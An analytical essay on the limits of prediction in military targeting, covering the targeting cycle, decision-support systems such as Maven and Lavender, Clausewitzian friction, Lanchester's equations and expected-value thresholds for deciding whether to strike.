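# Limits of quantified prediction and decision support in military targeting

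## How targets are chosen and what decision-support tools do

Military targeting means choosing what to attack, deciding how to attack it, and checking the result. Armed forces repeat these steps in a process called the targeting cycle, which starts from a commander's aims and ends with an assessment of the strike. Several armed forces now use software that finds possible targets in images and intercepted communications, ranks them, and estimates the effects of a strike. How far commanders can rely on this software depends on how well data can predict events in war, what errors result when it can't, and whether the people who approve strikes catch those errors.

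A targeting aid is a decision-support system that people use to find, rank, assess or recommend targets. Decision-support systems are software that gathers and analyses data and offers information or recommendations to a person who decides. Militaries also use them for maintenance, supply and personnel. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates these systems to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always gives the same answer for the same input. Newer systems use machine learning, in which the software fits a statistical pattern to large amounts of past data without anyone writing the rule down.

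### One building through the cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the US version of the targeting cycle into six phases, and NATO's *AJP-3.9* (2021) has almost the same six. In practice, staffs run some of the phases at the same time and return to earlier ones. The example used here to illustrate the phases is an imaginary bus depot on the edge of a town, where the enemy may be repairing the launcher trucks of its air-defence missiles.

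Targeting starts with a commander's objective rather than a specific target such as a depot. If the objective is to let friendly aircraft fly over a stretch of coast, the commander issues guidance that makes enemy air defences a priority and sets out how the staff will measure progress. Software contributes little at this stage. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, judged that AI support for these higher-level aims was still mostly an aspiration, though wargaming software might shape them indirectly.

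Analysts then identify the parts that keep the air defences running: radars, launch sites, command links, fuel, munitions and repair. They ask how much the air defences depend on each part and how easily an attack could damage that part. For the depot, they ask how soon after its loss the first launchers would go out of service, whether another garage could take over the work, and how many days rebuilding would take. If the depot looks worth pursuing, an analyst opens an electronic target folder and records where the building stands, what it does for the enemy and why that matters.

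Image-recognition models pick out vehicles in drone and satellite pictures, other models search phone calls and radio traffic, and a fusion system combines the results. A ranking model can then order the candidate targets. Vendors also offer large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to draft briefings.

So far the depot is only a candidate. The commander may ask intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking again that the building matches its description in the folder. Vetting is optional in the US system. Vetting every target would overstretch the agencies, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff want it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterisation or a possible civilian use. An unfavourable answer does not bind the commander. A board then validates the target by checking that attacking it would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement,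 which are the military's own orders on when it may use force. NATO's board includes operations, intelligence and legal staff and is led by the commander or a delegate.

The legal adviser at that table works with three duties above all:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
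- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: they must do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

If the depot still runs the town's buses, it may be a dual-use object, one that serves both civilians and the military. If it is unclear whether a normally civilian building contributes to military action, NATO tells its staffs to presume that it does not. A validated depot goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if attacking it is subject to conditions, such as a ban on certain munitions. A separate no-strike list covers hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places.

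Specialists next match a weapon to the building, a task called weaponeering. This is the most settled calculation in the cycle. The models use the structure's size, shape and hardness, the altitude and range of release, and the angle of fall to calculate the probability of damage or the number of weapons needed to achieve a given probability. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that small changes in circumstances can make an estimate inaccurate, and that it excludes whether the aircraft will survive to reach the target, which the same specialists estimate separately with the planners.

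Trained and certified personnel also estimate collateral damage, the unintended deaths, injuries and destruction that the strike may cause. Blanchard and Bruun report suggestions that AI could improve these estimates by mapping critical infrastructure, and they mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition. US doctrine rules out reaching a decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds the regional command's criteria, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

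The depot now competes with the other targets on the list. There may be more of them than the force has aircraft and munitions to strike, so the staff ranks them, draws a cut line and submits the list to the commander. Staff can condense a thick folder on the depot into a short brief for the commander, presented with the weapon options, the collateral estimate and the probability that the weapon reaches the target. Planning software can lay out alternative courses of action and show which weapons are available. In NATO's process, the approved list is a formal order to engage. Human review, the check a person makes of a recommended target before a strike is approved, therefore has to happen before the list is approved. After that, the only remaining check is what the crew can notice.

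The crew still matters, because under NATO doctrine an attack should stop if it becomes apparent that the depot is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Software can help by keeping a target's position up to date, which is more useful against moving targets. A launcher truck that leaves the depot and parks under a bridge is a target of opportunity, and the staff has to answer the same questions about it, usually within the current day's operations.

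After a strike, analysts assess whether the bombs hit the building, whether repairs have stopped, and whether the air defences are weaker as a result. A photograph may show whether the building was hit, but judging the effect on the air defences can take weeks and a good deal of guesswork. Software can help assess the damage and write up the reports, and NATO also requires a mechanism for tracking civilian casualties. The commander then gets advice on whether to strike again, and the cycle restarts.

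### The systems in use

The best-known American targeting aid is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which fuses data streams and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported that the number of users had grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Maven has also displaced older data-analysis tools, and the Pentagon's AI chief put the number at "six, eight, ten" in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

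Israel uses two narrower systems, Gospel and Lavender. Gospel uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to locate and evaluate buildings, tunnels, bridges and other structures. According to Wood and colleagues, Lavender gives each person a risk score based on patterns of phone calls and messages, social-media connections and frequent changes of residence. It then ranks people by score and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Most public knowledge of Lavender comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel maintains that a human operator must always approve a strike, and has played down the technology as something like a glorified Excel sheet.

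Ukraine's Delta is closer to a shared map. Troops, drones and other sensors feed in sightings of enemy forces, and units see the combined sightings on one screen.

Wood and colleagues argue that debates about decision-support tools should separate intelligence processing from target recommendation, because a recommendation lets a person delegate the gravest part of the work, choosing who might die. That distinction seems right, but it doesn't guarantee that processing tools are safe. Wood and colleagues concede that both kinds of tool can make exactly the same mistakes. A wrong symbol on a map can also lead to a strike, though with more human steps in between.

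### Description, prediction and recommendation

Blanchard and Bruun sort the output of these systems into descriptions, predictions and recommendations, and one screen can show all three. "Four launcher trucks are in the yard" is a description. "Two bombs of this type will bring down the roof" and "the enemy will need three weeks to move the repairs elsewhere" are predictions. "Strike the depot before the bridge" is a recommendation, and it includes a value judgement. Somebody decided, perhaps years earlier while designing the software, how much weight to give a repair depot relative to a bridge.

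A forecast of what a bomb will do to a roof deserves far more trust than a forecast of what an enemy will do. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. Engineers can repeatedly test a bomb on a roof, but they can't make an enemy commander face the same situation again. According to CSET, part of the uncertainty about what an enemy will do is irreducible, so better software would not remove it.

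Descriptions also need some suspicion, because many are inferences. Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a truck. But a claim that a man belongs to an armed group, based on his phone calls and changes of address, is a guess about a fact that no sensor has recorded. The scores Lavender assigns to named people are inferences of this kind, not observations.

A false positive is a person or object that a system wrongly marks as a target. Precision is the share of marked targets that are real ones. If software marks 100 buildings as air-defence workshops and 80 of them are, it has produced 20 false positives and its precision is 80 per cent. Precision in this sense is separate from a weapon's accuracy, since a guided bomb can land within a metre of its aimpoint even when the target is a false positive.

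Calibration concerns the confidence figure that may accompany each mark. In a well-calibrated system, nine in ten of the buildings given 90 per cent turn out to be workshops, as do six in ten of those given 60 per cent. Good calibration does not ensure good precision. If a staff accepts every building above 50 per cent, even a perfectly calibrated system will give it many false positives, correctly labelled as doubtful. People have to decide where to set the threshold, and that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be.

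### Where support shades into autonomy

Blanchard and Bruun define an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and apply force to targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons operate in the strike phase, whereas decision-support systems can be used in any phase of the targeting cycle.

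Autonomous weapons and targeting aids differ in practice in how an error leads to a death. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same error by a targeting aid causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it. Human involvement therefore protects civilians only if that person is able to challenge, correct or ignore the output.

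The American Patriot air-defence missile system shows how small the difference between decision support and automatic engagement can be. In manual mode, Patriot detects and selects an object in the sky, and the operator decides whether to engage it. In auto-fire mode, the system engages by itself. A single setting switches between the two. Suppose an operator in manual mode has a few seconds for each object, no other source of information, and the habit of pressing the button whenever the prompt appears. This is officially decision support, but the launches would look the same as in auto-fire mode, and the operator would engage every false positive.

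Blanchard and Bruun call a person in that position a "passive approver". They conclude that any line between the two categories has to depend on how people use a system, including who must authorise what, and not on the equipment alone. Nadibaidze and colleagues distrust even the word "support", because it assumes that the software strengthens the human part in the decision, when in many cases the software appears to weaken it. The same thing could happen to the bus depot without a missile battery. A validation board is a check on the software if it asks for a second photograph and sometimes turns a target down, but not if it signs every folder it receives.

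## What strategic theory says about calculating war

Long before computers existed, military thinkers argued about whether anyone could calculate the course of a war. The best-known sceptic is Carl von Clausewitz (1780–1831), a Prussian officer who fought against Napoleon. In his unfinished book *On War*, he concluded that mathematics has no firm basis in war and that, of all human activities, war is most like a gambling game. In the twentieth century, some engineers and historians were more hopeful and wrote equations for battles. The dispute matters for targeting aids because ranking targets by their importance to the enemy requires forecasting how the enemy will fare without them.

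People now tend to call all of war's unpredictability the "fog of war". The Bulwark's *The 'Fog of War' Is No Excuse* points out that Clausewitz wrote about fog and twilight but never used that phrase. It entered military writing later, and Lonsdale Hale, a British officer, used it as a title in 1896 to mean a commander's ignorance of where the enemy and his own troops really are. Besides such ignorance, Clausewitz's *On War* deals with friction, chance and an opponent who reacts, and computers help with some of these problems much more than with others.

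### Information, friction, chance and the enemy

A commander can know his own position but depends on reports for the enemy's. Clausewitz thought that many reports contradict each other, even more are false, and most are doubtful. He worried more about reports that agree, because contradictions make an officer look harder, while a run of reports that confirm and embellish one another can push an inexperienced officer into a decision he soon regrets. Software that combines sources can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an intercepted call and an informant both indicate that a bus depot repairs launcher trucks, but both got the story from one mechanic. A system that treats them as independent will count the mechanic's story as two confirmations.

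Data and computing help more with this problem than with any of the others. In January 1991, during the Gulf War, at least two Iraqi brigades tried to move south through Kuwait at night, expecting the dark to protect them. An American radar aircraft spotted them, and air strikes stopped them before they reached the Saudi border. Barry Watts, a retired US Air Force officer who led the work on operations and effects for the Air Force's official survey of the air campaign, recounts this in *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* (1996). But more information doesn't always make a commander more certain. Clausewitz noticed that news arrives bit by bit, and that a new fact is often enough to make a commander doubt his plan but not enough to give him a better one.

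Friction is Clausewitz's name for the many small difficulties that separate war in practice from war on paper. He illustrates it with a traveller who expects to cover the last two stages of the day's journey easily, on a good road with post-horses. But he finds no horses, or bad ones, at the second-to-last station. Then the country turns hilly, the roads get worse, night falls, and he is glad to arrive at all. An army meets such difficulties constantly because it consists of individuals, any one of whom can cause a delay. American planners had about five months to script the first two days of the 1991 air campaign. On the third day, the first they planned as events unfolded, several F-111F bombers had to abandon their missions because they couldn't find their refuelling tankers.

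Software can remove some friction, for example by matching tankers to bombers or warning that a target folder calls for a munition the base has run out of. But the staff then depends on networks, power supplies and compatible data formats, any of which can fail at a bad moment. *Clausewitzian Friction and Twenty-First-Century War* (2024), an article in the Naval War College Review, similarly concludes that new sensors, networks and computing appear to reduce some kinds of friction, but they amplify others and may add new ones.

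Chance would remain even if every report were true and every unit did its job. Clausewitz gives the example of weather, where fog stops a battery from firing at the right moment or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. A staff can learn from data how often such things happen. With records of thousands of flights, a planner can estimate how many of 40 aircraft will break down and keep a few in reserve, but can't predict which ones will fail. Accidents can also help an attacker. *‘Shadows of Uncertainty’* (2010), a study of chance in Clausewitz's work, stresses that he saw chance as a source of opportunities as well as of ruined plans. A force with something in reserve is better placed to use those opportunities.

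The last difficulty in calculating war is that the enemy also thinks. Clausewitz compares war to two wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, and distinguishes it from a living force acting on a lifeless mass. While an intelligence analyst spends ten years studying an enemy, the enemy may be studying the analyst's methods.

Iraq's nuclear programme is a good example. After Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad in 1981, Watts explains, the Iraqis concluded that a reactor is a large, fixed target. They gave up on plutonium, which required reactors, and switched to enriched uranium. They pursued three enrichment methods in parallel, dispersed the work, bought parts through front companies and built decoy facilities. Most Western observers believed that the programme lay largely dormant for at least five or six years after the strike. At the end of the 1991 war, US intelligence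 listed eight nuclear targets and believed that five had been destroyed. International inspectors later found some 39 nuclear facilities at 19 locations. Before the war, intelligence agencies had thought Iraq was some years, perhaps a decade or more, from a weapon. One of the chief inspectors afterwards put the time to a first crude device at 18 to 24 months.

More satellite pictures would probably have raised the count of eight, but the more basic problem was that the American-led Coalition didn't understand what kind of programme it was looking for, partly because of the 1981 strike. Extra computing power helps least in a case like this, because the enemy made its choice after seeing what the attacker could do, so no earlier record contained it.

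### Known odds and unknown odds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds by calculation or from a long record, from uncertainty, where they don't. The distinction shows the limits of Clausewitz's comparison of war with gambling. A card player faces risk, because the player knows what is in the deck but not which card comes next. In war, nobody has a full list of what could happen, and the enemy may add to it.

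By this test, much of what Clausewitz calls chance is risk, or can become risk once someone has kept good records. Examples are a bomb fuse's failure rate and a camera's rate of misidentifying buses as launcher trucks, as long as the buses and the light stay like those in the tests. But whether the enemy will respond to the loss of the depot by repairing trucks in a school gymnasium is a matter of uncertainty.

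Some statisticians reject Knight's distinction because a person can always put a probability on a single event by naming the odds at which he would bet on it. Such probabilities are useful, because an analyst who writes "70 per cent" is easier to argue with than one who writes "likely". Clausewitz did not object to estimates as such, and told officers to let the law of probability guide them. But checking the calibration of an estimate takes many similar forecasts whose outcomes are known, and those exist for fuses but not for how a particular enemy will respond to a particular strike. A screen may show 70 per cent beside both, and the commander cannot tell from the figure that only the fuse estimate is backed by a record of past outcomes.

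### Equations for battle

The most famous attempt to calculate battles came from Frederick Lanchester, an English engineer who built cars and studied flight, during the First World War. Lanchester imagined two forces of A and B units that fire at each other. Each unit in the first force destroys enemy units at a rate *a*, and each unit in the second does so at a rate *b*. The losses per unit of time are then:

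dA/dt = −*b*B and dB/dt = −*a*A

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that *a*A² − *b*B² stays constant throughout the fight. If both sides fight to the end, the winner is the side whose effectiveness, multiplied by the square of its starting numbers, is larger. This is Lanchester's square law. Numbers are squared because a bigger force fires more shots and also spreads the enemy's shots over more of its own units.

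If 1,000 units fight 800 equally effective units, the larger side wins with √(1,000² − 800²), or 600, survivors. It loses 400 units while destroying 800. The predicted winner changes if each of the smaller side's units is more than (1,000 ÷ 800)², or 1.5625, times as effective as an enemy unit, an advantage of about 56 per cent.

| Advantage of each unit on the smaller side | Predicted winner | Survivors |
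|---|---|---|
| None | Larger side | 600 of 1,000 |
| 25 per cent | Larger side | 447 of 1,000 |
| 50 per cent | Larger side | 200 of 1,000 |
| 60 per cent | Smaller side | 122 of 800 |
| 100 per cent | Smaller side | 374 of 800 |

The arithmetic is exact, but someone has to supply the rates *a* and *b*, which cover everything about the battle except the number of units. Surprise changes these rates, since troops caught asleep hardly fire at first. Terrain and morale change them too, because dug-in defenders are harder to hit and soldiers who lose their nerve and hide destroy nothing. A staff that puts the smaller side's advantage at 50 per cent, give or take ten percentage points, can't say who will win. Peacetime tests aren't a safe guide to the rates either. The naval tactician Wayne Hughes held that militaries consistently overestimate their weapons before using them in combat, a point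 Gallitelli (2025) takes up in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*.

Even the choice of equation depends on what the troops can see. The square law assumes that every unit can find a target and that survivors shift their fire at once. If both sides fire blindly into an area, they hit more when the area is more crowded, so the larger force loses one of its two advantages. Under Lanchester's linear law, which covers that case, the same 1,000 units would beat the same 800 with only 200 survivors, and the smaller side would win if each of its units were just over 25 per cent more effective. A smoke screen could therefore change the predicted winner even if both sides kept the same weapons.

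The square law is still useful for lopsided fights. If 1,000 units meet 300, the smaller force has to be more than eleven times as effective per unit to win, so a staff can be quite wrong about morale and still predict the winner. Calculation is least reliable for close fights, where a commander most wants to know the outcome.

Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel turned military historian, tried to measure the missing factors. His Quantified Judgment Model multiplies a force's strength by factors for circumstances, such as terrain and posture, and then by a factor for combat effectiveness, which includes leadership, training and cohesion. Dupuy estimated combat effectiveness from past battles. If strength and circumstances made an attacker 1.5 times as powerful as the defender, but the battle went as if the two were equal, he would rate the defending troops as 1.5 times as effective as the attackers.

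This is a sensible way to compare armies in history. It is a weaker basis for prediction, because the effectiveness factor also includes the effects of luck and of every mistake in the rest of the formula. A planner who applies the factor to the next battle has to assume that the troops and their luck will be about the same.

Gallitelli, an Italian army major, reviews the debate among researchers about how well such models work. In the models' favour, Christopher Lawrence drew on Dupuy's theories and a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991, and found that force ratios help to explain who won. South African operations researchers, however, found mathematical discrepancies in Dupuy's effectiveness formula and doubted that models descended from Lanchester's apply to real battles. Joshua Epstein published a third model in 1985, which follows a battle as it unfolds and includes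 factors such as the willingness to give up ground. The US Congress warned in a 1988 publication that neither this model nor any other quantitative method could predict the outcome of a real conflict, because nobody can quantify leadership, morale or tactical skill.

However, Epstein built the model to judge how NATO should spend its money, which is an easier question. A model may correctly show that anti-tank missiles would help more than extra tanks even if its estimate of the final result is badly off, provided the error affects both options about equally. Similarly, a targeting aid's ranking of two depots can remain correct despite considerable error in the underlying forecasts, unless the error affects one depot much more than the other.

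### Can technology remove friction?

In the 1990s the argument moved from equations to sensors. Admiral William Owens, then vice-chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that technology might lift the fog of war. He planned to link existing sensors, weapons and command systems so that American forces could detect, track and classify most or all of the militarily relevant objects in a cube of space 200 nautical miles on a side. In 1993 a study group at a Washington think tank went further: it expected information of near-perfect clarity within minutes or seconds, and hoped to deny the enemy any information.

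Watts wrote *Clausewitzian Friction and Future War* largely as an answer to such forecasts. He uses "friction" broadly, to include false information, chance, the enemy's reactions, danger, exhaustion, resistance within one's own forces, physical and political limits on force, and a poor fit between ends and means. Owens's cube deals with the location and type of objects, so it could show a commander every truck but not what the drivers had been told to do the next day. Even if it had worked perfectly, it would have supplied much of the missing information but left most of the other problems on Watts's list unchanged.

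The Gulf War is Watts's main evidence. The Coalition had satellites, stealth aircraft and laser-guided bombs, and it flew over 68,000 armed sorties while the Iraqis flew fewer than 1,000. Yet low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned F-117 stealth attacks on the second and third nights, and bad weather cancelled all F-117 attacks on the second day of the ground offensive. Commanders moved bombing to higher altitudes to avoid anti-aircraft guns, and Watts suspects that unguided bombs dropped from there often missed by 200 feet or more. By the fourth day of the ground offensive, the theatre commander, General Norman Schwarzkopf, didn't know where his leading forces were. Key ground commanders had expected the Iraqis to stand and fight, but the Iraqis began a wholesale withdrawal, and about 840 of their tanks ended the war outside Coalition control.

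The Coalition won overwhelmingly despite its own friction, which Watts explains by saying that the Iraqis suffered far more. He argues that the difference in friction between the two sides decides battles, so a force should use technology to widen that difference rather than try to eliminate its own friction. This seems right as a guide to winning, but a relative advantage does not protect people from mistaken strikes, because an attacker with much less friction than the enemy can still bomb the wrong building.

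Watts also claims that friction was about as large in 1991 as in the German attack on France in 1940, but his evidence is thin. He compares how quickly each side made decisions and how many good options it had left, and admits that these measures are rough and miss part of what he means by friction. Some of his examples are also dated. Satellite-guided bombs can now hit a fixed target through cloud, which reduces the friction caused by weather, and many units carry devices that report their position. Watts foresaw the improvement in bombing but warned that an enemy might interfere with the satellite signal. Russian forces in Ukraine have since done so, restoring some friction by throwing some guided weapons off course.

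Watts's closing argument overreaches. He writes that anyone who expects friction to disappear would have to overturn nonlinear dynamics, the second law of thermodynamics, evolutionary biology and Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. But Gödel's theorems concern what a formal system of arithmetic can prove, and they imply nothing about whether a drone can find a target.

Nonlinear dynamics is the serious item on that list, and Watts owes much of his treatment of it to Alan Beyerchen, a historian at Ohio State University. In a linear system, doubling the input doubles the output, and the whole is the sum of its parts. Beyerchen argued in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity, and the Unpredictability of War* (1992) that war lacks both properties and that Clausewitz had seen this. Each side's actions change the conditions under which the other acts, so a small event can have a huge effect or none.

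Nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out prediction. Lanchester's square law is nonlinear, and its results take a minute to work out by hand. Prediction becomes difficult when feedback keeps magnifying small errors. In Watts's account of war, commanders act on a picture that differs slightly from reality, the results widen the gap, and they act again. Better sensors then help less than expected. If an error doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only about ten days.

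### Comparing war with the weather

The main objection to this scepticism is that weather is also nonlinear, yet forecasts are still useful. Edward Lorenz showed in the 1960s that tiny errors in measuring the atmosphere grow until a forecast is worthless, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at around two weeks. Within that limit, forecasts save lives and money. They can also help without being certain. A planner who hears that cloud over the depot is more likely than not can choose satellite-guided bombs instead of laser-guided ones.

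The objection refutes the claim that nonlinearity makes calculation pointless. Beyerchen's argument supports a limit on how far ahead forecasts can reach, and that limit may be long for some things in war and very short for others. This doesn't show that war is as predictable as the weather. Weather forecasters don't face an opponent who tries to make their forecasts fail. They have well-tested equations for the atmosphere and measure it all over the world, many times a day. They run a model repeatedly from slightly different starting points to see how far the results spread, and they find out within days whether they were right.

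Computers can beat opponents who react, so that last difference matters less than it might seem. In 2019 a program called Pluribus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, defeated professional players at six-player poker. Poker has hidden information, chance and rivals who bluff, which covers most of Clausewitz's list. Pluribus could learn by playing against copies of itself because the rules of poker are fixed and complete. A computer can deal any number of hands and determine who won each one. Armies have wargames and simulations, but people have to write the rules for them, including Lanchester's *a* and *b*, and a real enemy doesn't have to follow those rules. Leo Tolstoy made a similar complaint in *War and Peace*, where he contrasted war with chess, in which both players see the whole board.

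Unlike rain, success in war has no agreed definition, a problem central to *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* (Renic, 2026). Neil Renic, who teaches military ethics at the University of New South Wales, examines whether AI could help governments judge if a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and thinks it would mostly distort their judgement. For Ukraine, success might mean retaking Crimea, recovering everything that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. Because the meaning of success changes from war to war and even within a war, past wars don't form a set of comparable cases from which software could learn. Software can record the size and equipment of armies but not their will to fight, so Renic fears that decision-makers will give too much weight to what they can count. He cites American statistics in Vietnam as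 a warning.

Renic's other example, NATO's 2011 intervention in Libya, is more telling because the calculation would have been correct. A good model would have forecast the quick military victory that followed, but the country then collapsed politically. A better forecast of the fighting would not have helped, because the decision-makers had asked too narrow a question.

This argument has two limits. First, human foresight is also poor. Renic acknowledges this, noting that Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly in 2022. The limits of prediction are therefore a reason to distrust confident predictions from people as well as from software. Second, showing that the software makes matters worse would require comparing decisions made with and without it. Renic offers reasons to expect harm, including a tendency to prefer action over inaction, but does not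 make that comparison.

Renic writes about decisions to go to war, but many questions in targeting are narrower. Whether a strike has collapsed a roof is about as clear as whether it has rained, and a planner can use software to judge it with some confidence. The problem Renic describes applies in full to whether the strike has brought a tolerable peace any closer, and the planner has almost no basis for putting a number on that.

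Renic advises leaving some slack in the process. A system tuned for maximum efficiency works well while conditions stay as its designers expected but breaks when they change. Global supply chains broke in this way during the COVID-19 pandemic. For decisions about force, slack is time for people to weigh political, legal and moral considerations before they act. An air force similarly keeps spare aircraft because it knows that some will break down. It can calculate how many it needs from its maintenance records, but nobody has a comparable record for how much time a decision will need.

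## Prediction, judgment and the decision to strike

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), Jon Lindsay, who studies technology and war at Georgia Tech, distinguishes prediction, which software can supply, from judgment, which people have to supply by deciding what matters and how much. To use an example like Lindsay's, a weather forecast can put the chance of rain at 40 per cent, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet and how much they mind carrying the umbrella.

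Lindsay worked out the distinction with Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) describe machine learning as making statistical prediction cheaper. They use "prediction" to mean filling in any missing information, which includes recognising a truck in a photograph as well as forecasting an enemy's next move. In the bus depot case, the pictures and intercepted calls are data, and "an 80 per cent chance that this is a launcher workshop" is a prediction. Deciding how bad it would be to bomb the town's only bus garage is a judgment.

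Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that as AI makes prediction easier, armies will need more good data and clear judgment, and therefore need people more, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. Armies may not act on that need. *Beyond Targeting*, a CSET study (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), reports that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If some of the other 1,980 used to question doubtful target folders, the corps reduced the judgment available to it when, by Goldfarb and Lindsay's reasoning, it needed more.

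### Sorting tasks by data and aims

An earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), sorts military tasks by whether data are plentiful and whether the judgment is easy to define in advance.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation does well (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (targeting errors) |
| **Difficult judgment** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People do better (strategy, command) |

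Software can run much of a spare-parts office because the office has years of records and a clear aim, but a commander choosing what to fight for has neither. For targeting aids, the dangerous combination is a clear instruction and poor data, because the machine will carry out the instruction anyway. Goldfarb and Lindsay give the example of an autonomous weapon that fires on civilians or friendly troops because of false positives.

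Few tasks stay in one cell. Counting tanks in open desert is a different problem from counting them in a town with a scrapyard. The aim can also be less clear than it looks. "Find launcher trucks" is fairly definite, but "find members of this armed group" requires somebody to decide whether the cook and the paymaster count as members.

Lindsay later applied a more detailed test, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's list of eight conditions that suit machine learning. These include well-defined inputs and outputs, large sets of past examples, clear feedback, and a pattern that doesn't change quickly. Lindsay finds nearly all eight hard to meet in war, and points out that if AI speeds war up, stable patterns will be even harder to find. The list dates from 2017, and parts of it are out of date. It rules out tasks that need long chains of reasoning or common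 sense, and machines have since improved a lot at both. The conditions that concern war itself, such as clear feedback, have not become any easier to meet.

One condition is that the task tolerates error. Commanders accept that some bombs will miss, so this condition looks easy to meet, but deciding how much error to accept requires judgment, and that judgment can be written as a number.

### The probability at which a strike pays

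Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, model a decision as a choice between a safe action, which pays the same whatever the facts are, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on them. Judgment is the costly work of figuring out the payoffs. For a strike, let V be the value of hitting a real target, C the cost of hitting a wrong one, and p the probability that the target is real. Holding fire counts as zero. The expected gain from striking is then:

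pV − (1 − p)C

This is positive only if p is greater than C/(V + C). If a wrong hit is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the threshold is 0.9. The next table keeps the prediction at 0.93 and changes only the judgment.

| Cost of a wrong hit | Threshold | Expected gain at p = 0.93 |
|---|---|---|
| V | 0.50 | 0.86V |
| 4V | 0.80 | 0.65V |
| 9V | 0.90 | 0.30V |
| 19V | 0.95 | −0.40V |
| 99V | 0.99 | −6.00V |

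Two officers can accept the same 93 per cent figure and justifiably disagree about the strike if they have different thresholds for acting. Better software would settle their disagreement only if it moved the figure above or below both thresholds.

V has to include everything that changes when a real target is hit. If the workshop would otherwise return launchers to service, preventing that adds to V, and the deaths of bystanders subtract from it. If the harm outweighs the benefit, V is negative and no probability makes the strike worthwhile.

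The formula also lets a staff that badly wants a target justify striking on weaker evidence by exaggerating the target's value. If the workshop becomes three times as valuable and C stays the same, the threshold drops from 0.9 to 0.75. The legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target does not weaken as the target's value rises, so it makes more sense to treat the threshold as a test that a strike must pass in addition to the legal ones.

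All of this assumes that p is right. Suppose C is 9V and the software gives a building a p of 0.95. The expected gain is 0.95V − 0.45V, or 0.5V. If only 75 per cent of the buildings with that score are real targets, the expected result is actually 0.75V − 2.25V, a loss of 1.5V. Over 100 such strikes, the staff would hit about 25 wrong buildings instead of the five they expected.

With C at 9V, each percentage point of overconfidence lowers the expected value of a strike by a tenth of V, so a small error can reverse the decision at 0.91 but is unlikely to at 0.99. A staff that knew about the overconfidence could read 0.95 as 0.75 and hold fire. But test results may not reveal the problem, because a score that was accurate in testing will be too high where real targets are rarer. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these systems, call the confidence estimates of image classifiers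 "often dubious" because a classifier can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

### Waiting for a second look

The formula compares striking now with never striking. Usually there is a third option, which is to send the drone round again.

If C is still 9V and the 0.95 probability is correct, striking now is worth 0.5V. Suppose a second look would show for certain whether the target is real, and a real target has a probability *s* of still being there afterwards. Waiting is then worth 0.95*s*V, because the staff strikes only real targets and loses the ones that leave. This is more than striking now is worth if *s* is above about 0.53. So even at 95 per cent confidence, well above the threshold, waiting is better unless a real target has nearly an even chance of getting away.

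A second look is rarely perfect. Suppose it confirms a real target nine times in ten and wrongly confirms a false one two times in ten. If nothing moves in the meantime, waiting and striking only on confirmation is worth about 0.77V, still about 50 per cent more than striking now. If the target might move, waiting is better only when a real target has at least a 69 per cent chance of staying put.

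The case for waiting for a second look is strong when the target is a depot, which can't move, unless repairs inside are about to put launchers back in action. The case is weaker for a launcher truck parked under a bridge, because it may leave in minutes. The value of waiting also depends on the second look being independent of the first. A new photograph of the same roof under the same cloud delays the decision and adds very little information.

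A screen that shows only a target and a score leaves out the option of waiting for more information. To include it, the software would have to predict how long the target will stay and what another sensor could add. Software could reasonably help with both predictions.

### Learning values from past decisions

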